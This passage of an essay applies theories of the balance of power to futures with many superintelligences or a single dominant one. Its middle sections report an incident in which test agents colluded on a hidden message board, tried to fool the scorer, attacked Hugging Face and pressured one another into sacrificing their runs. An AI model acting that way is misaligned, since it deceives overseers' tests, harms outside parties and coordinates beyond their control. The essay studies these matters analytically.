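He probably borrowed the terms, since using the same pair of words for the distribution of power is unlikely to be a coincidence. It is much less clear that he borrowed any of the theory.

Bostrom used "multipolar" only once in the 2006 note, when he warned of the risks of creating a singleton by force "in a multipolar world where opposing agencies have significant powers". His warning does not depend on how many such agencies there are. None of the five works in his reference list is by a theorist of polarity. They are Drexler's book on nanotechnology, Mark Gubrud's paper on its military consequences, Hanson's paper on the space race, Robert Wright's book *Nonzero* on the growth of human societies, and an earlier paper of his own.

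Gubrud comes closest to the subject. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom had already used two of Gubrud's ideas: arms race instability, in which every competitor has an overriding reason to keep adding weapons, and crisis instability, in which every competitor has an overriding reason to strike first. If nanotechnology creates both, two roughly equal rivals will arm as fast as they can until some crisis starts a war. The ideas come from Cold War nuclear strategy, as does "threat that leaves something to chance", a phrase of the strategist Thomas Schelling that Bostrom quoted in the same paper. Bostrom therefore knew some of the literature on international security, but he didn't call the two rivals a bipolar system, which a student of Waltz would have done.

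Bostrom could have known the words without reading Waltz. Krauthammer's article had appeared in *Foreign Affairs*, a magazine with many readers outside universities, about fifteen years before the note. Bostrom may have picked up "multipolar" from such general reading and later formed "unipolar" as its opposite. That would explain why a unipolar world has a ruler in *Superintelligence* but not in international relations.

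Bostrom seems to have used the words without adopting the theory's predictions. Waltz predicted that states will balance against any power that threatens to dominate them and imitate the methods of the most successful states. Bostrom's chapter on multipolar scenarios mostly takes its predictions from elsewhere. It draws on Hanson's economics for wages, Malthus for population growth and theories of bargaining for treaties. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relate their model to research on the technology of conflict, and their inequality does not rely on research that counts great powers.

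The language of poles brought with it an image of a few large powers facing one another, which makes it natural to assume that each power acts as a unit, that we can count the powers, that they last, that they want to survive, and that they don't copy themselves or merge. Critics have questioned all of these assumptions about states, and the assumptions are less secure for machines.

### Does each power act as one?

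The best-known criticism of treating a government as one actor is Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis. Allison argued that what looks like a government's decision often results from organizations following routines or officials bargaining with one another. On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow. If President Kennedy had thought Khrushchev made that decision, he might have ordered an attack in return.

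An incident in July 2026 is a hard case for counting poles among machines. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. It meant to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared message board, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

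Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI to investigate. They had far more material than they could read, so they depended heavily on AI tools that were often unreliable. The agents were also nothing like great powers, since they ran on OpenAI's computers and Hugging Face was able to cut off their access. We can't learn from this case how superintelligent rivals would treat one another, but it does show how badly our usual ideas about agents may fit software.

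The agents soon had something like a bureaucracy. One of them became an organizer, and METR estimated that it sent about 10 percent of the assignments on the board while it was active. Agents who got assignments often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that came down from the organizer. The agents also developed rules for holding or vetoing one another's actions, but their coordination sometimes broke down into conflict.

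Still, the group could act together when it found a promising target. Of 533 agents who had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and were active during it, over 90 percent quickly joined in. Few governments could redirect that share of their staff so quickly. But the agents had a common aim, since many of them had impossible tasks and all of those were looking for a way to get a passing score. We can't infer that they would have kept acting together if one agent's success had required another's failure.

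### Can we count them?

Scholars disagree about the number of poles even when they agree about most of the facts. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Superpower's Hubris* summarized a 1999 article by the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who argued that the unipolar moment had passed and that Washington hadn't noticed. Krauthammer's *The Unipolar Moment Revisited* (2002) opened by repeating his claim that the world was unipolar. The European Union is hard to count because its members share a market and a parliament but keep separate armies. Krauthammer had ruled out Europe as a pole in 1990 because European governments responded separately to the crisis in the Gulf, though he thought Europe might act as a single power in the twenty-first century.

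With software, we first have to decide whether to count agents, models or companies. The Hugging Face attack involved about 700 agents, all started by one company and running on only a few models. The main model was an unreleased one that OpenAI used internally. Redwood Research reported that another, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity.

The choice of what counts as a pole can decide an argument. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that every new AGI has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values. If one AGI defeats all the others, there is a 10 percent chance that the winner shares those values. In a large population of AGIs, about a tenth would share them, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think this is probably safer for people.

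Suppose there are twenty AGIs, each with a 10 percent chance of being on our side. If their values are independent, the chance that at least one is on our side is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. If the twenty are copies of four models and each copy shares its model's values, the chance falls to about 34 percent. If they are all copies of one model, it is 10 percent, the same as with a single winner. Twenty AGIs that bargain and fight like separate powers might therefore give people no more protection than one.

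### Do they last, and do they want to?

Waltz admitted that his comparison between states and firms fails in one respect, because firms often die and states seldom do. He asked which would still be around in a hundred years: the United States, the Soviet Union, France, Egypt, Thailand and Uganda, or Ford, IBM, Shell, Unilever and the tractor maker Massey-Ferguson. He said he would bet on the states, perhaps even on Uganda. Uganda still exists, but the Soviet Union, one of the two poles of his day, broke up twelve years later.

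An AI agent may last for only a few days. About ten hours after the message board started, its founder met a new agent with the same task and gave it a dossier of the research so far. The new agent became the organizer. Early on 12 July, a large share of the runs ended at once, for reasons METR couldn't determine. By that morning, all the central coordinators METR had identified were gone. The board remained, but activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply, partly because the attack had produced little that helped with the scorer.

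In a lasting state, an office remains after the official leaves. Messages on the board remained after their writers were gone, but the board seems to have depended a good deal on particular agents. With future AIs, what lasts might be a trained model, which a company can restart whenever it likes, or a goal that one model passes on to the next. A power might then disappear for a month and return unchanged.

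Waltz also assumed that states seek at least to survive, because a state has to survive to achieve anything else it wants. People often give the same reason for expecting AIs to resist shutdown. Waltz didn't claim that every act of state aims at survival, and he allowed that a state might prefer to join another, as East Germany did in 1990.

For an AI, though, the argument supports preserving a goal more than preserving the agent that has it. If Ann's copy will finish her work just as well, Ann has less reason to keep herself running. Some of the agents that METR studied ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but would give the others useful information. Several crashed or ended their own runs this way. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressured them. One recruiter told an agent that it had already lost its chance of a good score and that its sacrifice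 would save "hundreds" of others.

Many of these agents thought they had nothing left to lose, and a run would have ended anyway when its budget ran out, so they weren't necessarily altruists. But their behaviour doesn't fit well with a theory in which each unit looks after itself first. Careless states tend to disappear, so the states that remain are fairly careful. Self-sacrifice need not die out among agents, though, because a company can launch the same model again after a thousand runs have sacrificed themselves.

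### Copies and mergers

Waltz thought that the structure of international politics had changed only once in modern history, from multipolar to bipolar. The number of participants on the message board, by contrast, went from 1 to over 50 within a few hours, and rose again when more batches of agents started on 10 and 11 July. Some agents formed teams with others who had the same task, whom they called "exact duplicates". They were duplicates only in their assignments, and METR didn't report that their minds were identical. But a company could easily run thousands of identical copies.

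Copying would also cause trouble for any agreement that gives each power an equal share. If three AIs divide a planet equally, each gets a third. But if one of them then makes nine copies of itself and every AI has an equal claim, that one and its copies get ten of the twelve shares. The Soviet Union did a milder version of this when the United Nations began in 1945. Stalin obtained separate seats for Ukraine and Byelorussia, both parts of the Soviet Union, which gave Moscow three votes in the General Assembly. The other governments could tolerate this only because the number of extra votes was small.

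States do merge, as the two Germanys did, but it usually takes years of negotiation and leaves people who remember the old arrangement. Two AIs might adopt a common goal and combine their resources in an afternoon. The number of poles would then fall from two to one, even though the same computers were still running.

### When the simplification is good enough

Waltz knew that governments contain quarrelling departments, but he argued that a theory's assumptions should be judged by whether they are useful, since they aren't meant to be accurate descriptions. Economists who assume that firms maximize profits can often predict how a tax will affect prices without knowing about conflicts inside the firms. Similarly, treating the United States and the Soviet Union as single actors helps explain why both wanted to avoid a direct war in 1962, but explaining the spy plane incident requires Allison's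 account of how organizations within a government behave.

In his 2000 article *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, Waltz granted that a theory no longer applies if the conditions it was made for have changed. He distinguished changes *in* a system, such as new weapons or faster communications, from changes *of* the system, such as the end of anarchy.

By that distinction, powerful AI that obeys its owners is a change in the system. If the United States and China each have AI that designs weapons and follows orders, the poles are still two states, and the assumptions hold about as well as they did. A singleton would be a change of the system. A world of machines that copy themselves and merge is harder to classify, because it might remain anarchic while its units stopped resembling states.

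For such a world, we can relax one assumption at a time and see whether the answer changes. The inequality that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use still applies under many of these changes. If the second machine is ten thousand copies that disagree with each other, it still stops the attack as long as some of them prepare a defence in time, and the disagreements only make *D* longer. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's argument about safety is less robust, because it depends on whether the copies share one set of values or have many.

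## Whether the number of powers predicts stability

Scholars count the great powers mainly because they suspect the number affects how often states go to war. People who write about AI make similar claims when they call a singleton or a balance among machines "stable". That word has at least three meanings, and a world can be stable in one sense but not in another.

### Three meanings of "stable"

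"Stable" can mean that there are no major wars, that the number of powers doesn't change, or that the same rulers stay in charge. The five great powers of Europe fought the Seven Years' War from 1756 to 1763, and all five were still great powers when it ended. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the number of superpowers fell from two to one without a major war. Rome had four emperors and a civil war in the year 69 but remained a single empire.

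Karl Deutsch and David Singer's *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964) defines a system as stable if it will probably keep its essential characteristics, with no nation becoming dominant, most members surviving and no large-scale war. A set of reading notes, *deutsch and singer multiple power* (2008), quotes this definition. The paper defines a single state as stable if it is likely to keep its independence and territory without having to fight for survival.

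The partitions of Poland show why the second definition is needed. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the country among themselves in three steps between 1772 and 1795, without going to war with one another over it. Most states in the system survived, but Poland didn't. In a world of rival superintelligences, humans might be in Poland's position.

Arguments about AI often start with one meaning of stability and end with another. Bostrom wrote that a singleton might be "perpetually stable", meaning that nobody could ever overthrow it. That doesn't imply peace, since a singleton could let its members fight as long as none threatened its supremacy. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count an outcome as multipolar if one machine fails to disable its rival in their first encounter. They argue that multipolar outcomes are safer for people, but that depends on whether the machines keep fighting after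 that encounter.

### Are more powers safer?

Deutsch and Singer thought a world with more powers would be more peaceful. With only two, every dispute sets them against each other, and each comes to see the other as the enemy. If there are five, one country's opponent over a border may be its ally on trade, so both have a reason to keep the quarrel small. Each power also has less attention to give any one rival, and Deutsch and Singer supposed that a country must give a rival some minimum share of its attention before the two move toward war.

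A group of *n* powers contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that could quarrel. In the table, each power is assumed to divide its attention equally among the others. The last two columns show the total danger across all pairs under two invented assumptions, with the danger in a two-power world set at 1.

| Powers | Pairs | Attention for each rival | Total danger, if a pair's danger is proportional to attention | Total danger, if it is proportional to attention squared |
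|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 6 | 33% | 2 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 10 | 25% | 2.5 | 0.63 |

Under the first assumption, extra powers make the world more dangerous, because the number of pairs grows faster than each pair's share of attention shrinks. The second assumption suits an arms race, in which both sides have to react to each other, and under it extra powers make the world safer. A minimum share of attention would have a sharper effect. If the minimum were 30 percent, no pair in the five-power world would reach it. But real countries don't divide their attention equally. Before 1914, for example, France worried much more about Germany than about Japan.

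Deutsch and Singer expected multipolar systems to destroy themselves in the long run, though they thought a world of two tight blocs was considerably less stable. They hoped that a move toward more powers in the 1960s would give people time to find a better basis for world order.

Waltz (1964), in *The Stability of a Bipolar World*, argued instead that a world with two powers is more stable. In the Cold War, each superpower could retaliate after a nuclear attack, so neither could gain by striking first. Each could also restrain its allies, as the United States did in 1956 when Britain and France seized the Suez Canal. Waltz agreed that more powers would divide a government's attention, but he thought this would lead to more miscalculation. Waltz (2000) added that it is hard to judge how strong a coalition is or whether it will hold together. Five powers can split into two camps in fifteen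 ways, while two powers can do so in only one.

In *Bipolarity and War* (1984), Frank Wayman used the outbreak of the First World War as an example. Germany felt surrounded and had only one ally in Europe, Austria-Hungary, so it promised to support the Austrians in their dispute with Serbia. The Austrians then made demands that Serbia couldn't fully accept, Russia mobilized, and Germany put its war plan into action. A power that didn't need its ally could have let the Austrians face Serbia alone until they compromised.

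Wayman's other example is less convincing. He classed the war between Athens and Sparta as multipolar because each city relied on its allies, but a simple count of the leading powers gives two. If every two-power system that ends in a great war is reclassified as multipolar, no such war can count as evidence against the theory.

Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that a world with one great power is both durable and peaceful. He thought it would last because the United States was so far ahead that no other state could challenge it for decades. He thought it would be peaceful because no state would be competing for first place, and the leader would have reasons to manage other countries' security. In his view, the main danger was that the United States would stop taking part in world affairs.

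In *Unrest Assured* (2011), Nuno Monteiro disputed the second claim. A small state that quarrels with the only great power can't turn to another great power for protection. It may try to get nuclear weapons instead, and the great power may attack before the small state gets them. Between 1991 and 2003, the United States fought Iraq twice, and Serbia and Afghanistan once each.

Wohlforth and Monteiro are partly writing about different wars. A world with only one great power cannot have a war between great powers, however many smaller wars that power fights. Wayman went further and defined a system as unipolar if no states in it are hostile enough to fear each other. By that definition, a unipolar world is peaceful whatever the distribution of power.

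### What the statistics show

Wayman thought that Waltz might be right and that Deutsch and Singer might be too, because Waltz was mostly concerned with how strength is divided, and Deutsch and Singer with how countries line up. These two patterns do not always match. They did in the early 1950s, when two superpowers led two tight blocs. By the early 1970s, the same two superpowers were still far ahead, but the blocs had loosened. In the Second World War, nearly every country joined one of two camps, but neither camp depended on a single power.

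To test this, Wayman used data on the major powers from 1815 to 1965, much of which Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey had collected for a study published in 1972. He looked at how power was distributed about every five years and compared each result with the wars of the following five years. He called power bipolar if the two strongest countries had more than half of all the major powers' capabilities, and multipolar otherwise. He measured the size of a war in nation-months, so three countries fighting for ten months would count as thirty.

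By this measure, power was multipolar 34 percent of the time, and 27 percent of the wars began in those years. That difference is too small to mean anything. But three-quarters of the wars in multipolar years were large, while three-quarters of those in bipolar years were small. These results support Waltz on the size of wars but not on their frequency.

To measure how countries lined up, Wayman counted blocs, which are groups in which every member has a defence pact with every other. If three of five powers form a bloc, the bloc and the other two powers make three independent sides out of a possible five, and the score is 0.6. Looser alignments tended to come before more peaceful periods in the twentieth century, as Deutsch and Singer would expect, but before more war in the nineteenth. Wayman suggested that countries expecting a war may have left their blocs to keep their options open,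 but he lacked the data on hostility needed to check this.

Wayman settled on his theory before he looked at the data, which makes the results more credible. But he has only about thirty readings, one every five years over 150 years, and consecutive readings mostly describe the same countries. The large multipolar wars include both world wars, and the second grew partly out of the first. The correlation also shrinks if he draws the lines between large and small wars, or between bipolar and multipolar years, in different places. None of his correlations explains even half of the variation in war.

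The results also depend on what a researcher counts. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita counted blocs among all states, not just the major powers, and found that the twentieth century had more war when more pairs of blocs were possible. In his data for 1960, Finland and Mongolia form a bloc. Adding that bloc to ten others raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 55, as adding NATO would. The 1950s were the most tightly divided decade since Napoleon by Wayman's measure, but among the most multipolar by Bueno de Mesquita's.

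Later work did not settle the question. In *Power Concentration and Interstate Conflict*, Ray and Bentley (2010) reviewed almost four decades of research that used the 1972 measure of how unequal the major powers are. They found the results inconsistent and the theories behind them mostly implausible or illogical.

Comparing pairs of countries gives researchers far more cases. *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online textbook, does this for the years 1816 to 2014. Stronger countries were more likely to start confrontations, but very unequal pairs were less likely to have one. The chapter treats these findings as contradictory, though both could be true. Suppose two equal countries each have a 5 in 1,000 chance of starting a fight, for a total of about 10 in 1,000. In an unequal pair, the strong country might have a 7 in 1,000 chance and the weak one 1 in 1,000, for a total of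 about 8. The chapter also found that the effects were tiny in practice. Even thousands of pairs can't show whether five great powers are safer than two, because all the pairs in a given year share the same number of great powers.

There is even less evidence about a world with a single great power. Wohlforth (2012), in *Review of Unrest Assured*, counted about 38 journal articles from 1990 to 2011 with "unipolar" or "unipolarity" in the title, but modern history has only one global example. It is also hard to separate the effect of having two superpowers from the effect of nuclear weapons, which arrived at almost the same time.

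### Could one ruler last forever?

Bostrom wrote that a singleton could be perpetually stable only if it had surveillance, mind control or other security technology good enough to prevent any internal challenge. He didn't explain how the people or machines running that technology would stay loyal for thousands of years.

In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan wrote that he thought the weak point of totalitarian regimes was succession. The Soviet Union relaxed after Stalin died, and China after Mao, because the next leaders were less committed to the old methods. Better technology might remove this weakness by letting a dictator live much longer or use genetic or brain tests to choose loyal successors. Caplan gave a 5 percent chance, which he admitted was a guess, that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last at least another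 thousand.

In "AGI and Lock-in" (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AI could solve the problem of succession much more thoroughly. An institution that already dominated the world could store detailed records of its goals and copies of a digital mind in many places. If an AI in office began to drift from those goals, the institution could restore it from a saved copy or ask a saved copy to judge its conduct. They thought such an institution could probably keep pursuing the same goals for millions of years, and possibly trillions.

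They claimed this would be possible but didn't predict that anyone would do it. The part about storage is easy to believe. With three copies, the institution can correct an error in one of them by majority vote. If each copy has a one in a thousand chance of an error in a particular place between checks, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least two copies are wrong there is about three in a million.

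Applying old goals to new situations is harder. Suppose a ruler in 2100 orders her AI to protect "people", and ten thousand years later it meets minds that are half human and half software. A saved copy of the ruler could tell the AI what she meant, but to answer well, the copy would have to learn a great deal about the new world, and learning might change her values. If the AI resets her whenever that happens, she can never understand the question well enough to answer it.

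This objection is weaker than it first appears, because a ruler may be content with a rigid answer. A tyrant who wants only to stay in power can accept that her old self would misjudge many things. Generous and flexible values may therefore be harder to lock in than crude ones.

Distance also makes control difficult. A government on Earth would hear about a revolt fifty light years away fifty years late, and its fleet would need at least another fifty to arrive. So the government would have to give each colony reliable guardians before the colony ships left. If any colony escaped its control and grew strong enough to resist, there would be more than one power.

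A singleton can also be stable while its goals change. One example would be a world republic with regular elections. Caplan's evidence about dictators doesn't apply to such a republic, because replacing leaders is a normal part of how it works. So we shouldn't take the permanence of a singleton as evidence that one generation's values would last forever.

### One aligned machine in ten

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judged that several superintelligences are safer than one. They based this judgment partly on the example in which each AGI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned with human values.

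They wrote that people may survive if a "critical mass" of AGIs is aligned, but they didn't say how many that would take. The answer changes the result. With twenty AGIs, the chances are:

| Aligned AGIs needed | If values are independent | If all twenty share one model's values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 10% |
| 2 | 61% | 10% |
| 3 | 32% | 10% |
| 4 | 13% | 10% |
| 5 | 4% | 10% |

If people need five defenders out of twenty, they are better off with a single winner. The number of defenders needed matters even more in a larger population. Among ten thousand independent AGIs, almost exactly a tenth will be aligned, so people would almost certainly survive if 5 percent were enough and almost certainly not if they needed 20 percent. The large numbers that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein rely on could therefore favor either many AGIs or a single winner.

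Correlated failures, as in the last column, are a serious objection to relying on having many AGIs if one aligned AGI would be enough. But if people need five aligned AGIs, correlation helps, because it preserves the 10 percent chance that everything goes right.

People might join a coalition, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hoped, but the AGIs that don't share human values might form one too. Even if eighteen of the twenty AGIs each want something different, they may agree that they would all benefit from taking the land and power stations people use, and divide them as Poland's neighbours divided Poland. To prevent this, the two aligned AGIs would have to offer the others something better or ensure that they would lose more than they gained from the seizure.

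In their formal models, they mostly assume that AGIs won't settle conflicts by bargaining. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that bargains can fail when each side hides its strength or can't be trusted to keep a promise. A weaker AGI has little reason to hand over resources if the stronger one can take them and attack anyway.

This assumption is hard to reconcile with the hope for coalitions. A coalition that includes people may not hold together if AGIs can't keep bargains, but if they can, they may keep the peace among themselves and leave people out. People benefit most in intermediate cases, where some AGIs make lasting agreements with people but hostile AGIs can't unite against people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein didn't estimate how likely that is.

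They acknowledged that endless fighting among AGIs could kill human bystanders. Suppose people start out safe in a multipolar world but face a 1 percent chance each year of a war that kills everyone. After about 229 years, their chance of survival falls to 10 percent, the same as under a single winner. If the yearly risk is 0.1 percent, this takes about 2,300 years. Whether the multipolar world is safer therefore depends on how long the danger lasts, as well as on how many machines there are.

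Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also cautioned that some ways of bringing about a multipolar world can make people less safe. More AGI projects would shorten the leader's head start, which makes a single winner less likely. But they would also make it harder for people to agree not to build AGIs at all, or to catch dangerous ones in time.

### What the machines would need to have in common with states

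Even if Waltz was right that two nuclear superpowers are safer than five ordinary great powers, we could apply his conclusion to AIs only if we knew that the facts he relied on were still true.

In the Cold War, a country could lose most of its cities and still destroy its attacker. An AI might also be able to retaliate if it kept copies in hidden places. But a rival with copies of its own could recover from losing a data centre, so the AI would need a way to threaten something its rival couldn't restore. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simplest model doesn't include this sort of deterrence. In that model, a successful attack disables the victim for good, and a completed defence stops every attack. They later allowed for sanctions or retaliation against an attacker that fails, but the victim of a successful attack still can't retaliate.

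Territory matters because armies have to cross it. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) notes that nuclear weapons and distance between states both favour defence. A cyberattack, however, can cross an ocean in a fraction of a second. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cited research suggesting that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace when both sides invest little, but that defenders may gain it as both invest more.

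A simple example shows how much investment that might take. Suppose a defender's software has 100 flaws, and each side finds one at random. The attack works unless both find the same flaw, so it has a 99 percent chance of success. If each side finds 99 flaws, the attacker still has a 99 percent chance of knowing the one the defender missed. The defender can be sure of stopping the attack only by finding every flaw. Real defenders can also limit the damage from a flaw they missed, for instance by keeping important machines off the network.

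Even if attack is easier than defence among AIs, we can't conclude that they would fight more often. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* argues that war has been less frequent when attackers had a greater advantage, contrary to what most scholars had expected.

States also grow slowly enough for their rivals to adjust. Wohlforth could write about decades of American leadership because no country was likely to catch up in five years. Suppose one AI starts with 1 percent of the leading AI's resources but doubles them every month, while the leader doubles its own every two months. The smaller one catches up in a little over thirteen months. An alliance that makes sense in January may be useless by the end of the year, and a second technological jump could change the order even sooner.

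Finally, states can see a good part of one another's strength. During the Cold War, each side could count the other's missile silos and bombers in satellite photographs. An AI's abilities are much harder to see from outside. Two data centres may look the same from orbit while one runs a far more capable system.

Waltz would expect this uncertainty to cause miscalculation and war. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reached the opposite conclusion. Suppose an AGI thinks it is equally likely to be six months ahead of its rival or six months behind. If it prepares an attack and turns out to be behind, the rival may disable it first, so it has more reason to build defences. This effect is stronger when there are more rivals. An AGI with a 90 percent chance of beating any one rival has only a 39 percent chance of beating all nine, unless the same method of attack works on all of them.

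They attributed the disagreement to their assumption that AGIs can't bargain. States that know one another's strength can often agree on roughly the outcome a war would produce, without fighting. Machines that can't trust any agreement can't do this, so they can use knowledge of a rival's weakness only to decide when to attack. Making AIs' abilities easier to verify could therefore cause a war between machines that don't keep their agreements, even though it could prevent one between machines that do.
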